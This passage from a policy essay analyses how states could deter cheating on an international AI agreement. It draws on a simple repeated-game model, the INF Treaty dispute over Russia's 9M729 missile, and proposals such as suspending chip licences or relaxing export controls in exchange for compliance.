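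The American government spent years reviewing its options after concluding that Russia was cheating, and most of what it then did would have happened anyway. Members of an AI agreement could decide on a series of responses before signing. The reworked game shows that this could also make their threats more believable. Suppose the injured country can suspend the licences of the cheater's chips or cut off its supply of chips, instead of having to choose between racing and doing nothing, and that this leaves the injured country with 1 a period and the cheater with 0. The injured country would carry out this threat, because 1 is better than the 0 it gets by doing nothing, so the punishment works better than a race even though it is much milder. Complying is worthwhile as long as d^k is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 0), or 0.4, so a response within eight periods is enough.

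This depends on having such a response available. The United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips, so they could do this to China, but it is harder to see what China could do to them. A government may also refuse, with good reason, to install chips that a rival can switch off, since the rival might do so in a dispute over Taiwan. Prepared responses can also make escalation more likely, because a government that has promised to act within five days may act on weak evidence to protect its credibility. Responses that a government can reverse within hours carry less of this risk than sabotage or air strikes.

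Finally, the Soviet Union gave up its radar at Krasnoyarsk because it wanted a treaty that the United States could withhold. By 2014 Washington had little it could withhold from Russia in response to the 9M729. China wants American chips, and the Shenzhen meeting left the dispute over them unresolved, so an obvious offer would be to relax export controls only for as long as China complied.

But chips are what an AI agreement tries to limit, so giving them to China would help it cheat faster. In Gan's model, a weaker country with as much computing power as the stronger one catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States could reduce the danger by sending chips only to monitored sites, or by trading something else. Gan finds that if both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months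 instead of 18.9, because the research makes cooperation safer without speeding up cheating. It is doubtful, however, that Chinese leaders would value safety research as much as chips.

### Whether the comparison is too weak to use

A reader could reasonably object that the dispute over one missile, the 9M729, is a poor guide to whether governments would cheat on an AI agreement. The INF Treaty covered a weapon with no civilian use, held by two governments that already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. Russia probably did not want the treaty, and it lost little when the treaty ended. If governments come to believe that superintelligence could kill their own citizens, they will have a motive to comply that Putin never had. Otherwise, they will probably not sign anything strict enough to be worth breaking.

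Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, counted 128 agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that strong verification needs rivals who trust each other somewhat and also feel very vulnerable, which they think was true briefly around the end of the Cold War. They draw hope from the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed without the United States, Russia or China. A similar agreement might produce a norm against some AI weapons, but it would do little about superintelligence, because the countries most likely to build it would stay out.

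The objection is right about the payoffs. The INF dispute cannot show whether a violation would be worth 5 or 20 to a government in 2030, or whether a response would have to come within five weeks or five years. Using the American response lag as a forecast for AI also ignores that governments respond faster to things that frighten them. In October 1962, the United States got the Soviet government to agree to withdraw its missiles from Cuba about two weeks after American analysts identified them.

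The INF dispute is more useful as a guide to what happens between detection and response, because much of that did not depend on the weapon. American officials were slow to agree on a finding and unwilling to publish their proof, and Russia responded with complaints of its own. These problems would be at least as severe in a dispute over a data centre, where the evidence would be harder to interpret and the secrets more valuable. The Cuban missile crisis is probably a poor model for such a dispute, because computer records are unlikely to be as clear as a photograph of a missile site.
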